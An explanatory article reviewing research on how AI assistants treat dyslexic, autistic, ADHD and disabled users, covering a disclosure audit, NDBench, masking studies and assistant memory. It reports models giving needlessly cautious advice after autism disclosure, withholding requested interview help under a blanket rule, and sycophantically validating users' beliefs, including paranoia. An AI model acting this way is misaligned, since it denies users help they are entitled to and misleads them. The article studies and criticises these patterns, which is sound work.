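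An assistant should usually make corrections without commenting on them. A dyslexic adult has probably already had many comments on their spelling, and a list of errors is more text to read. Someone who wants to learn from the corrections can ask to see them. But the assistant should point out any correction that involved a guess about meaning, such as whether "Tusday" meant Tuesday or Thursday.

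### Misspelled questions

Misspellings can also affect the answer a user gets. Language models process text in fragments, and an unusual spelling breaks a word into fragments that appeared together less often in the model's training data. Context normally makes the meaning clear, so a user who asks how to draw "an angel of 60 degrees" will get help with geometry.

Abinitha Gourabathina and colleagues at MIT reported in 2025 that several language models were more likely to recommend managing a problem at home when patients' messages had stylistic changes such as typos, extra spaces, and hesitant or dramatic wording.

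That result doesn't show how much dyslexic spelling matters today. The models are old, typos were only one of the changes, and randomly inserted typos may not resemble dyslexic people's errors, which often produce a different real word. A better test would be to take questions written by dyslexic users, correct only the spelling, and compare how a current model answers each version.

An assistant can answer the question the user evidently meant without correcting the spelling. It doesn't need to decide whether the user is dyslexic. It should ask only when two readings would lead to importantly different answers. For example, somebody who types "hydroxalazine" might mean hydroxyzine, which treats itching and anxiety, or hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure. The assistant should ask whether the tablets are for itching, anxiety or blood pressure rather than show the two names side by side,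 because the names look so similar.

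## Autistic users asking for social advice

When a user asks about coworkers, friends or dates, knowing that they are autistic can change the advice an assistant gives. Someone deciding whether to join colleagues for a drink might mention being autistic because they expect it to matter. Blind, deaf and dyslexic users mostly need a change in the form of the answer, and an autistic user who wants a sales chart explained may need no change at all.

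Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, measured how much disclosing autism changes a chatbot's advice, and asked autistic adults what they thought of the results. Earlier studies they review found that some autistic people value chatbots as nonjudgmental and disclose their autism to get more relevant advice, while others fear stigma or a data leak. In one of those studies, autistic workers preferred a chatbot to a person for advice on workplace communication, but practitioners worried that its advice could mislead the workers and often took a non-autistic perspective. Some autistic people reject this use of chatbots altogether. A4A Ontario's *Canada’s Autistic Self-advocacy Organization Opposes AI Chatbots (Agents) in Autism Therapy* (2026) objects to AI replacing human connection.

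### Turning stereotypes into dilemmas

Wohn and colleagues built their audit in six steps:

1. They chose 12 stereotypes from earlier research: that autistic people have poor social skills, or are introverted, difficult, dangerous, unintelligent, weird, obsessive, aromantic (uninterested in romance), unemotional, creative, honest or mean.
2. They wrote a dilemma for each stereotype, with two reasonable options. For introversion, a user who feels drained after work asks whether to decline drinks with coworkers or go and bond with the team.
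3. Six language models each wrote 20 variations of every dilemma, which gave 120 per stereotype.
4. The researchers checked that the trait mattered by stating it, or its opposite, in the prompt. A model might get the drinks dilemma from a user who is "introverted" and again from one who is "extroverted".
5. They ran every dilemma ten times with a statement such as "I am autistic" and ten times without it.
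6. They compared the effect of disclosing autism with the effect of stating the trait.

With four versions of each prompt, this comes to 12 × 120 × 4 × 10 × 6 = 345,600 responses, or about 345,000.

Step 4 sets this audit apart from most earlier ones, in which researchers found a difference between groups and had to guess which stereotype caused it. Stating the trait significantly changed the advice in 64 of 72 combinations of model and stereotype. The main exception was "mean", where stating the trait significantly changed the advice of only two models. If disclosing autism made little difference in the dilemmas for that stereotype, that is almost no evidence about whether the models associate autism with meanness.

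The models are old. GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3 all date from 2024 or 2025, and several were small and cheap even then.

### The disclosure gap

Wohn and colleagues measured the effect of disclosure with a ratio. If P(autistic) is the share of responses that recommend an option when the user discloses autism, and P(none) is the share when the user doesn't, then:

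gap = |P(autistic) − P(none)| / the larger of the two

The gap is 0 if disclosure changes nothing and 1 if the model recommends the option in only one of the two conditions. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the largest gap in the audit. It advised declining a social invitation in 892 of 1,200 responses (74.3%) when the user disclosed autism and in 186 of 1,200 (15.5%) when the user didn't. Its gap is therefore (0.743 − 0.155) / 0.743 = 0.79.

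The plain percentages are easier to interpret than this measure, which changes depending on which advice one counts. The same answers give a gap of 0.70 if one counts how often Claude advised joining, which fell from 84.5% to 25.7%. A rise from 5% to 10% also has the same gap as a rise from 40% to 80%, although the second would affect far more users. And because the measure uses the absolute difference, it doesn't show whether the percentage rose or fell.

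### Which advice changed

Disclosing autism significantly changed the advice in 36 of the 72 combinations. The introverted, obsessive, aromantic and dangerous stereotypes accounted for 22 of those 36. The table pools the answers of all six models for these four stereotypes and for three others where disclosure hardly changed the advice.

| Stereotype | Advice counted | No disclosure | Autism disclosed |
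|---|---|---|---|
| Introverted | Decline the invitation | 35% | 74% |
| Obsessive | Stick with a favorite | 42% | 82% |
| Aromantic | Stay home instead of dating | 34% | 46% |
| Dangerous | Let a slight go | 36% | 43% |
| Honest | Protect someone's feelings | 37% | 38% |
| Unintelligent | Hand over a hard problem | 59% | 60% |
| Mean | Keep quiet about a mistake | 10% | 9% |

The effect on invitations is large enough to alter someone's social life. A person who asked about ten such invitations and always took the advice would go to six or seven without disclosing autism, and to two or three after disclosing it. Disclosure made all six models less likely to recommend accepting invitations and more likely to recommend familiar favorites. DeepSeek-V3 recommended the favorite film or restaurant 20% of the time without disclosure and 73% with it.

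The shifts on dating and confrontation were smaller and less uniform. Llama 4 Scout advised pursuing a date 51% of the time without disclosure and 31% with it, while Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed.

The result on intelligence is reassuring because the check in step 4 worked in that case. Every model was more likely to tell users to give up on a hard problem if they claimed to be unintelligent, but none was more likely to tell autistic users to give up.

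Some of the smaller significant results may be weaker than they look. The statistical test treats all 1,200 answers as independent, but they come from only 120 dilemmas, each repeated ten times. A shift from 35% to 74% would remain significant under a stricter test that accounted for this repetition, but Gemini's increase in recommending honesty, from 67% to 72%, might not.

### How much the stereotypes explain

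The models advised autistic users to decline invitations in 74% of responses, compared with 55% for users who described themselves as introverted, shy or similar. This suggests that the models don't simply treat "autistic" as another word for "introverted". Five of the six models showed this difference, while Gemini treated the two groups alike. Similarly, the models advised autistic users to stick with a favorite 82% of the time, compared with 69% for users who called themselves obsessive or inflexible.

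The "dangerous" dilemmas fit the stereotype even less well. In a typical one, the user asks whether to confront a stranger who bumped into them without apologizing. Llama and DeepSeek were more likely to recommend confrontation to users who said they were dangerous, but less likely to recommend it to autistic users. The models apparently did not associate autism with being threatening. Their advice may reflect an assumption that autistic people would handle a confrontation badly or be harmed in one, which is a different prejudice, or perhaps a reasonable worry.

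Wohn and colleagues also checked, for each model and stereotype, whether the dilemmas most sensitive to the trait were also most sensitive to autism. Some correlations were substantial, such as 0.60 for Gemini on "obsessive" and 0.55 for Claude on "introverted". But each model's average across the 12 stereotypes was between 0.01 and 0.33. Even a correlation of 0.33 means one effect accounts for only about 11% of the variation in the other.

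So something besides these 12 stereotypes was probably making the advice more cautious. One candidate is sycophancy, a model's tendency to give users the answer they seem to want. The user in the drinks dilemma has said they are tired, and a model that associates autism with disliking parties might tell them it's fine to stay home. A study in *Science* found that chatbots were overly agreeable about personal matters (described in Stanford, 2026). Users who got agreeable advice became more convinced that they were right and less empathetic, but still preferred it. If that holds for autistic users too, developers can't assume that cautious advice is good for them just because they rate it highly.

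### Four students and a group assignment

*Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (Park, Beltran and colleagues, 2026) tested one of the same models, GPT-4o-mini, for assumptions about autism when it isn't giving advice. The model played four college students who lived in the same dormitory and had an afternoon to finish a group assignment. One student was autistic, and the others knew it. Each of the four took that role in 30 of the 120 simulations.

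The simulated students talked in pairs when they came near each other. After each conversation, the software prompted both students to say how it had gone. The model wrote every answer, so the answers show how it portrays autistic people and those around them, but can't be evidence about real autistic students.

Non-autistic characters reported difficulties in 58% of conversations with an autistic partner, compared with 43% when neither was autistic. They said they had treated the autistic partner differently because of autism 77% of the time. The autistic characters rated how differently they had been treated at only 2.2 out of 10 and how well they had been treated at 9.2, but 76% of the time they still reported difficulties because their partner was not autistic.

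The researchers also read a sample of the explanations. The model typically had the non-autistic students check on the autistic student, break down ideas and show patience. It had the autistic student respond with gratitude. Park and colleagues conclude that the model portrayed autistic people as socially dependent.

Several of the questions encouraged this result. Asking a character whether it had difficulties "because of" someone's autism suggests an explanation, and a language model will often elaborate on what it is given. The comparison between 58% and 43% is better evidence, because that question didn't mention autism. But the researchers didn't try other labels, so it isn't clear how much of the difference is specific to autism.

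Park and colleagues offer the double empathy problem, an idea from an autistic researcher, as a corrective. It holds that both sides contribute when autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other. Autistic people may miss a hint, and non-autistic people often misread autistic people's expressions and intentions.

An assistant giving social advice should consider how both people may have contributed to a misunderstanding. Suppose an autistic user's manager wrote "it would be great to see this soon", the user finished the report on Friday, and the manager was annoyed. An assistant that assumes an autistic deficit would explain only what the user missed. A more accurate answer would add that the manager never gave a deadline, and suggest asking for one next time. But the assistant shouldn't assume that both people are always at fault, since sometimes a user really has been rude and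 needs to hear it.

### What eleven autistic adults thought

Wohn and colleagues interviewed 11 autistic adults in the United States, aged 22 to 65. The interviewer was autistic too and told them so. Participants saw bar charts showing how disclosure had changed the models' choices, each paired with one model's explanation of a choice. They then read pairs of ordinary, open-ended answers to the same question, one with disclosure and one without.

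Participants disagreed sharply about the models' cautious advice. One was furious that a model discouraged an autistic user from asking someone out, and thought such advice could do real harm. Another said the caution "kind of makes sense" in a similar scenario. A woman in her twenties welcomed advice that wouldn't push her into burnout, while a man in his thirties said, "it's keeping you safe. It's not helping you be you." Another participant noticed that models praised neurotypical users for standing out but urged autistic users to blend in, which amounts to advising them to mask (hide their autistic traits).

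Cautious advice can protect someone from exhaustion but also keep them from friends, partners and new experiences, which Wohn and colleagues call the safety-opportunity paradox. The same participant sometimes found the caution helpful in one situation and patronizing in another, so the paradox isn't only a matter of some autistic people being bolder than others.

Participants disagreed less about the style of the answers. They generally liked that answers to autistic users were more specific and suggested concrete things to do, and one dismissed the ordinary answers as "word vomit". A few found the extra structure condescending, and some objected to a clinical tone. The paper's title comes from a participant who compared one cold answer to advice for Spock, the strictly logical character in *Star Trek*. Participants were reacting to a few examples that the researchers picked, so their reactions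 don't show how often models adopt a clinical tone.

Explanations made participants more forgiving. Many assumed from the bar charts that the models were biased or condescending, but became less critical when they read a rationale about the user's comfort. One admitted they had "jumped to a conclusion that was more negative than the reality."

That participant may have been right the first time. The prompts told the models to choose A or B and then give a rationale, so a model could write a considerate explanation for a choice it had already made for other reasons. A kind explanation also doesn't make the pattern less lopsided. Ordinary users are in a worse position than the participants because they see one answer with its persuasive reasons and never see the bar chart.

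Despite their criticisms, most participants would tell an assistant about their autism when asking for interpersonal advice. One planned to tell ChatGPT as soon as the interview ended. Only one said they would not, because disclosure might change how the assistant phrased its answers.

### When a difference is bias

Audits of bias usually assume that a model should treat two groups alike. That assumption works for a résumé screener, which should not score an applicant lower for being autistic. It works less well for advice, and Wohn and colleagues argue that the same response can seem biased to one user and personalized to another.

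They argue that somebody who writes "I'm autistic" in a question about a party presumably wants the assistant to take it into account, so giving the same answer as it would without the disclosure would be strange and perhaps dismissive. A difference between the two answers therefore doesn't prove bias by itself. One has to know what the difference should be, and autistic people vary so much that no single adjustment will suit them all.

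I̶t does not follow that any difference is acceptable.

The uniformity of the shift on invitations is the strongest reason to call it a bias. Personal advice would depend on the person, and the models had no information about this user except the word "autistic". Research on dating also contradicts the assumption. Wohn and colleagues cite findings that autistic people were about as interested in romance as others but had fewer opportunities, which advice to stay home would reduce further.

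Caution is more justified when autism is relevant to something in the situation. Many autistic people find noise tiring, and a user who is already drained may have a harder evening in a crowded bar than their coworkers would. That is a good reason to mention the noise but a much weaker reason to recommend staying home, because the user may love loud bars or want to go anyway.

Nobody knows which kind of advice leaves autistic people better off. Scientific American's *For Autistic People, AI Companions Offer Promise and Risks* suggests that growing through confrontation still seems to require other people, which would be a reason not to steer autistic users away from confrontation. The same article quotes Catherine Lord, who has followed one group of autistic people for more than three decades, on the lack of real data showing that AI apps have any therapeutic benefit for autistic users. The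 audit also lacks data on outcomes, because it measured what models recommended and not what happened to people who followed the advice.

### Newer models and more realistic questions

No one appears to have published a repeat of the audit on 2026 models yet. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (2026), the closest recent test, examines how two models respond to system prompts about neurodivergence but doesn't rerun the dilemmas.

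*Curbside Chatbots* (2026) suggests indirectly that users' descriptions of themselves still affect how cautious models are. Across 35,055 answers about mental health, 41 models recommended consulting a professional in 95% of answers to patients and caregivers, but in only 66% of answers to clinicians. That difference is mostly sensible, because clinicians are already professionals. The study didn't compare users who disclosed autism with users who didn't, so it doesn't show whether newer models still tell autistic people to stay home.

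A repeat should also fix some problems with the original. The models had to pick one of two options, which participants found unrealistic. A real assistant could suggest going for half an hour, or proposing lunch instead. The prompt also disclosed autism bluntly, with the words "I have the following attribute", which is close to an instruction to use it. Testing an irrelevant attribute, such as being left-handed, would show how much of the shift came from that wording. Wohn and colleagues want to see real questions from autistic users, with fuller descriptions of their traits.

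### Three possible remedies

Wohn and colleagues suggest three ways to handle the conflict between safety and opportunity, none of which they tested.

Developers could train models to separate what a user wants from assumptions about autistic people. Someone who asks "should I push myself to go or just stay home and relax?" is hinting that they want reassurance, and a model can reasonably respond to that hint, but the word "autistic" doesn't contain one. This approach is the most important of the three because it would help people who never open a settings menu. But developers would need to know which differences in responses autistic people want, and Wohn and colleagues point out that no large dataset of autistic people's judgments exists. Without one, training on paired prompts with and without a disclosure of autism could teach a model to ignore the disclosure.

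Another option is to let users choose, perhaps with a slider that runs from comforting advice to encouragement to take chances. Participants liked the idea of control. One wanted a form for entering traits and personal goals, and another wanted to specify whether the aim was self-understanding or getting along with neurotypical people. But a slider would work poorly for anyone who wants encouragement about dating and caution about work parties, and people asking for advice often don't know which they need. It may be better for users to say what they want in a sentence, such as "I'm trying to make friends this year, so nudge me toward going." A request like this is specific, applies only where the user wants it to, and already works in any chatbot.

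The assistant could also show how the disclosure changed its answer. One participant recommended checking this by hand, asking the same question with and without mentioning autism. An app could automate the comparison, or run the question many times and display how often each recommendation came up. Users would then see something like the bar charts that made participants suspicious, which a single explanation can't show them. However, this takes more computing, and a user might treat the answer without disclosure as the correct one, when it may be based on a default assumption that the user isn't autistic.

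For everyday questions, an assistant can get much of the benefit by giving a specific reason for any change it makes. If the user asks about going for drinks with coworkers, it might reply: "If you'd like to know your coworkers better, I'd go for an hour. You mentioned being autistic, so if noise wears you out, you could arrive early and pick a quiet table. If you're too tired tonight, you could suggest lunch this week." The user can see how the disclosure changed the advice and correct the assistant in a few words if noise has never bothered them.

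## Users who put ADHD or autism in standing instructions

Most AI assistants let users save standing instructions, which the app adds to every new conversation. Someone might write "I have ADHD, so give me one step at a time" and never mention it again. The assistant then receives that sentence whether the user asks for help with a tax return or asks why a friend has stopped replying.

### Starting tasks and decoding messages

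For *Exploring Large Language Models Through a Neurodivergent Lens* (2024), Carik, Ping and colleagues searched 61 Reddit communities to learn what neurodivergent people use chatbots for. They kept the 27 about autism, ADHD, social anxiety or dyslexia, because the others had too few posts about AI. They read and labeled 1,653 posts, comments and replies from late 2022 to early 2024.

In the autism sample, 35% of posts were about communicating with other people, more than any other use. Members pasted in confusing messages to find out what the sender meant, or asked ChatGPT to make an email sound friendlier when colleagues might find it cold. In the ADHD sample, the most common use was work and productivity, at 26%. One person needed large tasks broken into small steps because the whole was overwhelming. Another lost attention partway through long documents and had ChatGPT summarize them.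 These percentages are shares of posts, not people, and people who had never tried a chatbot had little reason to post about one.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, found a similar mix in 3,984 posts about autism and ChatGPT on Reddit, X and Tumblr. Of the 239 passages about benefits that they labeled, 86 concerned translating between autistic and non-autistic ways of communicating, and 58 concerned planning or starting tasks. One user wanted to tell a colleague that three messages in a week had received only a vague reply about "later". ChatGPT turned this into a calm note asking the colleague to take the lead.

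*LLM Use for Mental Health* (2025), another analysis of social media posts, concludes that people with ADHD or autism use chatbots mainly as practical tools and not for emotional connection. The other two studies only partly support this. Emotional well-being made up 28% of Carik and colleagues' autism sample. One person in Ma and colleagues' study was at a public pool when they told ChatGPT that they were autistic and overwhelmed, and the reply helped. Someone in that position needs a sentence or two of calm advice, even if their standing instructions ask for headings and numbered steps.

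### Prompts that people write for themselves

Members of these communities also trade prompts. One that Carik and colleagues describe tells ChatGPT to act as an ADHD coach, ask for the day's tasks, and rank them by time and difficulty, with the easiest first to build momentum. Another member rewrote a popular life-coach prompt because it told ChatGPT to keep asking questions, which made their mind go blank. They thought this had to do with Asperger's, but plenty of autistic people would be happy to answer questions. An assistant couldn't have worked out either preference from a diagnosis.

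Trouble with prompting accounted for 52% of the difficulties the ADHD sample mentioned, so the people who most need a standing instruction may struggle to write one. An assistant could offer to draft one after the user has asked for the same change a few times.

### What a profile changes

A standing instruction can name a condition, give directions, or do both. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* compares these approaches using a benchmark called NDBench. Its authors, Gupta and Buryi, put 24 questions to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 under three conditions:

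- The model received only the question.
- It also received a profile of the user, which gave their condition, traits and preferences for format, detail and tone.
- It received the profile and four directions: use headings and lists, break tasks into steps with the easiest first, never advise masking, and briefly acknowledge the user's experience before giving advice.

The four invented profiles covered ADHD, autism, dyslexia, and autism with ADHD. Some questions were about planning, technical subjects or personal distress, and others invited the model to recommend masking. Two models answered 24 questions for each profile under each of three conditions, giving 576 answers.

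| Average change from no profile | Profile only | Profile and directions |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | +38.8 | +83.8 |
| Headings per answer | +1.6 | +2.2 |
| Words per numbered step | +6.0 | +12.6 |

Answers were 22% longer with the directions, but the share of lines in bulleted lists hardly changed. Both kinds of instruction cut hedging words such as "maybe" and "could" from about two per answer to fewer than 0.5, and raised emojis from almost none to about one.

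Gupta and Buryi conclude that the models reorganized their answers instead of merely changing their tone. The counts support that, but they don't show that the answers improved, because no neurodivergent people rated the answers. Someone with ADHD who loses track of long documents might not want an answer a fifth longer. Fewer hedges may suit a reader who dislikes vague language, but removing "might" from "this might be illegal" changes the advice.

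The profile alone had almost no effect on how much the answers encouraged users to mask, which two language models scored from 0 to 4. Claude averaged 0.56 without a profile and 0.58 with one, and GPT-5 averaged 0.78 and 0.76. Adding the directions reduced Claude's score to 0.31, a 44% drop, and GPT-5's to 0.50, a 36% drop. Elsewhere the paper reports these reduced scores as 0.29 and 0.40, which would make both drops nearly half.

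The audit of party invitations found that disclosing autism can make a model's social advice more cautious, but a developer can't count on disclosure to discourage masking. The directions worked better partly because they forbade what the judges were scoring. The result shows that the models mostly followed an instruction, but it doesn't show whether the instruction was a good one.

NDBench has other weaknesses. It collected only one answer for each combination of model, condition, profile and question. In the condition without a profile, each model received each question four times, so the 192 answers came from only 48 different pairings of model and question.

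The judges were also unreliable on most of what they scored. Gupta and Buryi measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance, and set a minimum of 0.67. Only two of the six measures passed, masking and validation (acknowledging what the user is going through). The paper's text gives 0.835 for masking and 0.735 for validation, while its table gives 0.808 and 0.700, but all four figures are above the minimum.

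Agreement on the other four measures, which included stereotyping and treating the user like a child, was near zero or negative. Gupta and Buryi suggest that these harms were too rare for the judges to detect consistently. That could be true of stereotyping, but agreement on treating the user like a child was −0.70. The judges disagreed about it far more than chance would predict, so we can't tell from their scores whether that harm was rare.

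### Comforting someone without confirming a belief

The directions in NDBench also raised the validation score, from 1.88 to 2.76 for Claude and from 1.70 to 3.31 for GPT-5. Acknowledging someone's distress usually helps, but an assistant that accepts a feeling can end up accepting the belief behind it too. Ma and colleagues labeled 50 passages about risks, and 18 of them concerned ChatGPT reinforcing delusions, paranoia or obsessive medical research by agreeing with the user.

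The posts Ma and colleagues quote are milder than that description suggests. Most warn other people not to use ChatGPT to diagnose autism. One user had it write a questionnaire based on the diagnostic criteria and concluded without "a shadow of a doubt" that they were autistic, more certainty than a chatbot can provide. But another first learned from ChatGPT that they might be autistic, and a professional confirmed it a year later. Ma and colleagues also argue that autistic users can't tell emotional support from factual confirmation, but their study had no comparison group, and plenty of non-autistic people make the same mistake.

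Personal conflicts may be a more common source of trouble. One user asks ChatGPT to identify gaslighting, which means manipulating people into doubting their own perceptions. This could help someone who often misses hints, but the assistant hears only one side. Suppose an autistic user writes, "My coworkers went quiet when I walked in. They're trying to get me fired, aren't they?" An assistant that only validates might agree that the office sounds hostile. A better reply is, "That must have been awful. You can't tell from their silence what they were discussing, though, and it may have had nothing to do with you. Has anything else made you worry about your job?"

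Ma and colleagues propose a system that detects high-stakes questions and switches from mirroring the user to checking facts. An abrupt switch could feel cold just when the user is most upset, so doing both in the same reply is probably better. If a frightening belief persists, the assistant should encourage the user to talk to someone they trust or to a clinician.

### How to seem normal in an interview

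Suppose an autistic user asks an assistant with the NDBench instructions, "How do I seem normal in my job interview on Thursday?" The instructions forbid telling users to "seem normal," act neurotypical or mask. They also tell the model to respect the user's stated preferences and not to lecture them about neurodiversity. These rules conflict here because the user is asking for the advice that the first one forbids.

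NDBench includes a similar question from a user whose boss keeps telling them to "read the room." The user asks how to force themselves to act more normal. Without a profile, both models gave practical advice about behavior in meetings. With the directions, both first told the user that acting normal wasn't the goal, and one added, "That's a them problem, not a you problem." Both then suggested ways to work out what the boss meant, which may well be more useful than tips on acting normal. But the user still has to attend the next meeting, and the boss may decide their raise.

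The right response depends partly on who wrote the rule. If the user wrote it after an exhausting year of masking at work, the question about Thursday is probably an exception, and the assistant can help while briefly mentioning the earlier instruction. If a developer wrote it for all neurodivergent users, it isn't a preference this user expressed. It also denies autistic people interview coaching that anyone else could get by asking.

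### What masking costs

The evidence against masking is substantial. *The relationship between autistic camouflaging and mental health* (Hodge and Meltzoff, 2026) reviewed 48 studies. People who masked more had more depression in 20 of the 24 studies that looked at it, more anxiety in 18 of 21, and more stress in eight of nine, though the strength of these links varied widely. *The association between autism, camouflaging and anxiety with suicidal ideation in women* links masking to suicidal thoughts and finds that anxiety explains part of the link.

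It is less clear how much of this harm masking causes. Anxious people may mask more because they fear rejection, and bullying may cause both anxiety and masking. Only one study in the review tested whether masking predicted later changes in depression or anxiety. It found that masking did not, and that neither condition predicted later changes in masking.

*Does Camouflaging Cause Reduced Quality of Life?* (Lundin Remnélius, Neufeld and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence of a causal effect by comparing 70 pairs of Swedish twins. Twins who masked more reported a lower quality of life than their co-twins, even when the two were identical. Genes and a shared upbringing therefore can't explain the whole link, but something that happened to only one twin, such as bullying, could still explain it. Also, only 22 of the 140 twins were autistic.

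Some forms of masking also seem to do more harm than others. The most widely used questionnaire divides masking into three parts. Compensation means copying other people or preparing for a conversation in advance. Masking in the narrow sense means monitoring one's body language and the impression one makes. Assimilation means forcing oneself to socialize and feeling unable to be authentic. Hodge and Meltzoff found five studies that compared how these parts relate to depression. Assimilation had the strongest link in four of them, and some studies found no link with compensation. The difference may be partly an artifact, because questions about assimilation overlap with questions about social anxiety.

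Preparing for an interview is mostly compensation, and the interview lasts perhaps an hour. In one study in the review, people who generally masked more reported more stress four hours later, but masking on a single occasion didn't predict later stress. This is modest evidence that one interview won't do much harm.

### Help first, then the cost

The user may also have good reason to mask. In *Access to employment*, a British study of hiring, only autistic participants reported having to mask to get a job. Other applicants may do something similar without calling it masking, but the study also cites evidence that employers prefer non-autistic candidates. Withholding advice doesn't change those employers, and it leaves the user less prepared for them.

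Many autistic adults already know the downsides of masking. Participants in *Experiencing Independence* mostly felt forced to mask, and some prepared scripts before talking to non-autistic people. In *Autoethnographic Insights from Neurodivergent GAI “Power Users”*, Glazko, Cha and colleagues (2025) studied their own heavy use of generative AI. All eight identify as neurodivergent, and they describe using AI both to conform and to save energy. They already knew the risks, so a lecture on authenticity would have told them nothing new.

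A user who gets a job by performing in the interview may have to keep performing for years. *Mental Health as a Key Mediator for Outcomes in Postsecondary Education* surveyed 140 autistic adults and found that doing better at school and work went with worse mental health, the reverse of the usual pattern.

An assistant can also make masking too easy. One person in Ma and colleagues' study used ChatGPT for more and more of their writing until they couldn't send an email without it, and called this "the ultimate masking." Sixteen of the 50 passages about risks were about losing one's own voice in this way.

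Ma and colleagues suggest "beneficial friction", such as requiring users to outline a task before the assistant helps. This might prevent some dependence, but for someone who can't get started, the outline is often the hardest part. Users should be able to choose this friction, perhaps by asking the assistant to comment on their drafts instead of writing them.

For the interview, the assistant can give useful advice first and then mention the longer-term cost. It might reply:

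> You could pick three examples from your past work and practice telling each one in under two minutes. If eye contact is hard, taking notes gives you a reason to look down. If a question is vague, you can ask whether they'd like a technical example or one about teamwork. You could also ask for the questions in advance. I'd ask what a normal day on the team is like, because acting a part for an hour is much easier than doing it every day.

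This reply helps the user prepare without telling them to force eye contact or keep their hands still. If the user asks what interviewers tend to expect, the assistant should explain. An employer may guess why the user wants the questions early, so the reply presents requesting them as an option. If the user returns the following week about a second interview, the assistant can leave out the reply's last sentence.

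A developer who wanted this behavior could replace the ban with a narrower rule: the assistant doesn't suggest masking unless the user asks about it, and then it helps and mentions the downsides at most once.

### Asking other people to adapt

Interview coaching still leaves all the adapting to the autistic applicant. *NeuroBridge* (Haroon, Toumanios and colleagues, 2025) presents a chat program, built in response to the double empathy problem, that lets non-autistic people practice adapting instead.

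The user chats with a character who is direct and takes words literally. If the user wants advice on speeding up a piece of software, for example, the program offers three versions of their message and asks them to choose the clearest. If they pick "Do you know how to speed it up?", the character may ask whether they want a yes-or-no answer or a list of methods. The program then explains both readings and suggests "What methods can I use to speed it up?" Other exercises cover figures of speech, ambiguous emojis and replies that sound blunt.

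Three autistic students advised on the design. The researchers gave the models examples of literal interpretations and never mentioned autism in the prompts, because they didn't want to bring in the models' stereotypes about it.

Twelve non-autistic people aged 18 to 34 tried NeuroBridge. Their agreement that it helped them recognize differences in communication style averaged 5.8 on a seven-point scale. Their agreement that it would influence how they communicated with autistic people averaged 5.6, but nobody checked whether it did. They also tended to agree (5.3) that social skills training can benefit autistic people, so they still partly saw autistic people as the ones who should change.

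The program also reinforced some stereotypes. One participant finished it thinking the character's reading comprehension was "a bit below average". A few became defensive during the exercise on bluntness, and one felt the feedback was "playing to" the character's whims. Several didn't find the supposedly blunt messages blunt.

In NDBench, GPT-5 and Claude both started adding emojis when told that a user was neurodivergent. But even a simple emoji such as a thumbs-up can be confusing in some contexts, as the autistic advisers explained after some participants doubted that anyone could misunderstand one.

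An AI assistant can help non-autistic people adapt to autistic people without a special program. If a hiring manager asks for interview questions, it can suggest "Describe a project you finished in the past year and what you did on it" instead of "Tell me about yourself." It can also suggest sending the questions to every candidate in advance, so that an autistic applicant doesn't have to ask for them or explain why.

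## Assistants that remember a disability

Assistant memory is a feature that stores facts about a user and brings them into later conversations. A standing instruction contains only what the user chose to write, but memory also stores details the user mentioned in passing. It can save a blind user from explaining their screen reader in every conversation, but it can also lead the assistant to mention a diagnosis from an earlier question about medicine when the user is planning dinner.

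Taheri and colleagues interviewed each of their 12 disabled adults about this for about an hour. The interviewer was also disabled and told them so. Eight participants reported more than one kind of disability, and most had a lot of experience with technology. The counts below therefore reflect the views of a small, fairly expert group on memory, and aren't estimates of how common each view is.

### Privacy as an expected flow

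Taheri and colleagues interpret the interviews through contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy depends on whether information flows as people expect in the setting where they shared it. A patient who tells a doctor about a drug problem expects the doctor to tell the pharmacist, but not the patient's employer.

The theory describes a flow of information by its type, the person it concerns, the sender, the recipient and the conditions under which it is shared. Suppose a user looking for a restaurant tells an assistant that they use a wheelchair. The user is both the sender and the person concerned, the assistant is the recipient, and the implied condition is that the assistant will use the fact to choose a restaurant. Memory changes that condition because the assistant can then use the fact in every later conversation. A user can therefore share something willingly and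 still object when the assistant brings it up a month later.

### Needs before diagnoses

When the interviewer asked whether they had told an assistant about their disability, six participants first described an instruction they had given it. One blind participant asks for answers without stray asterisks. Another participant, who sometimes gets fatigued, told the assistant not to give instructions that involve switching between windows. A participant with multiple sclerosis and an anxiety disorder doesn't mention either condition when formatting a bibliography, but mentions both when asking for feedback on their writing, so that the criticism will be constructive.

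Participants named a diagnosis mainly when the question was medical or when they expected the name to save them some explaining. One had told an assistant about their spinal muscular atrophy, which weakens the muscles, and assumed it would infer whether they could stand. When users give a diagnosis instead of listing their needs, the assistant may infer those needs wrongly.

### One disclosure, two recipients

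Six participants found it easier to tell an assistant about their disability than to tell people. They thought of the assistant as a helper that needed the facts and wouldn't judge them. One blind participant compared the assistant favorably with ride-hailing drivers, some of whom had canceled after learning that their passenger was blind.

Three others told assistants less than they would tell a person they trusted, mainly because they were wary of the company that stores the conversation. One of them admitted that caution was easier for someone who could rely on a sighted spouse and a paid visual interpreting service.

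Taheri and colleagues conclude that the two groups applied similar norms to different recipients. This would explain the results of an American Foundation for the Blind survey they cite. Asked who should read their private paperwork to them, 60% of respondents chose an AI over a person, provided that it kept no pictures and passed none on. If a technology company received the pictures, just 17% of disabled respondents chose the AI.

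The explanation doesn't fit the participant with the anxiety disorder, who uses ChatGPT without an account because they fear that the assistant itself will judge them. When they asked which jobs would suit their access needs, it effectively told them to toughen up.

### The bottle cap and the warning about standing

Seven participants welcomed an assistant that remembered their disability or other facts about their bodies. One was pleased when ChatGPT suggested wheelchair-accessible outings without a reminder. Memory is an accessibility feature for people who type slowly, so weakening it to protect privacy would make their lives harder.

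But assistants also brought up remembered facts in conversations where they weren't relevant. A participant with muscular dystrophy had mentioned that caregivers prepare things for them in the morning. Whenever the assistant suggests a glass of water before bed, it adds a reminder to have the caregivers loosen the bottle cap, even if no caregiver is there. The participant has given up correcting it and scrolls past the reminders.

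The same participant keeps separate nutrition and mental health personas in one assistant. They once asked it where to have dinner with a friend, without using either persona, and it objected that a restaurant didn't fit their diet. Another participant does research for clients, and an assistant began listing the clients' employers as the participant's own.

Five participants had the opposite problem, in which the assistant ignored a physical limit they had stated. The participant with spinal muscular atrophy, who can't stand, asked about a medication and got a warning not to stand up too quickly. The participant with the bottle cap reminders once said they felt unwell, and the assistant suggested a walk.

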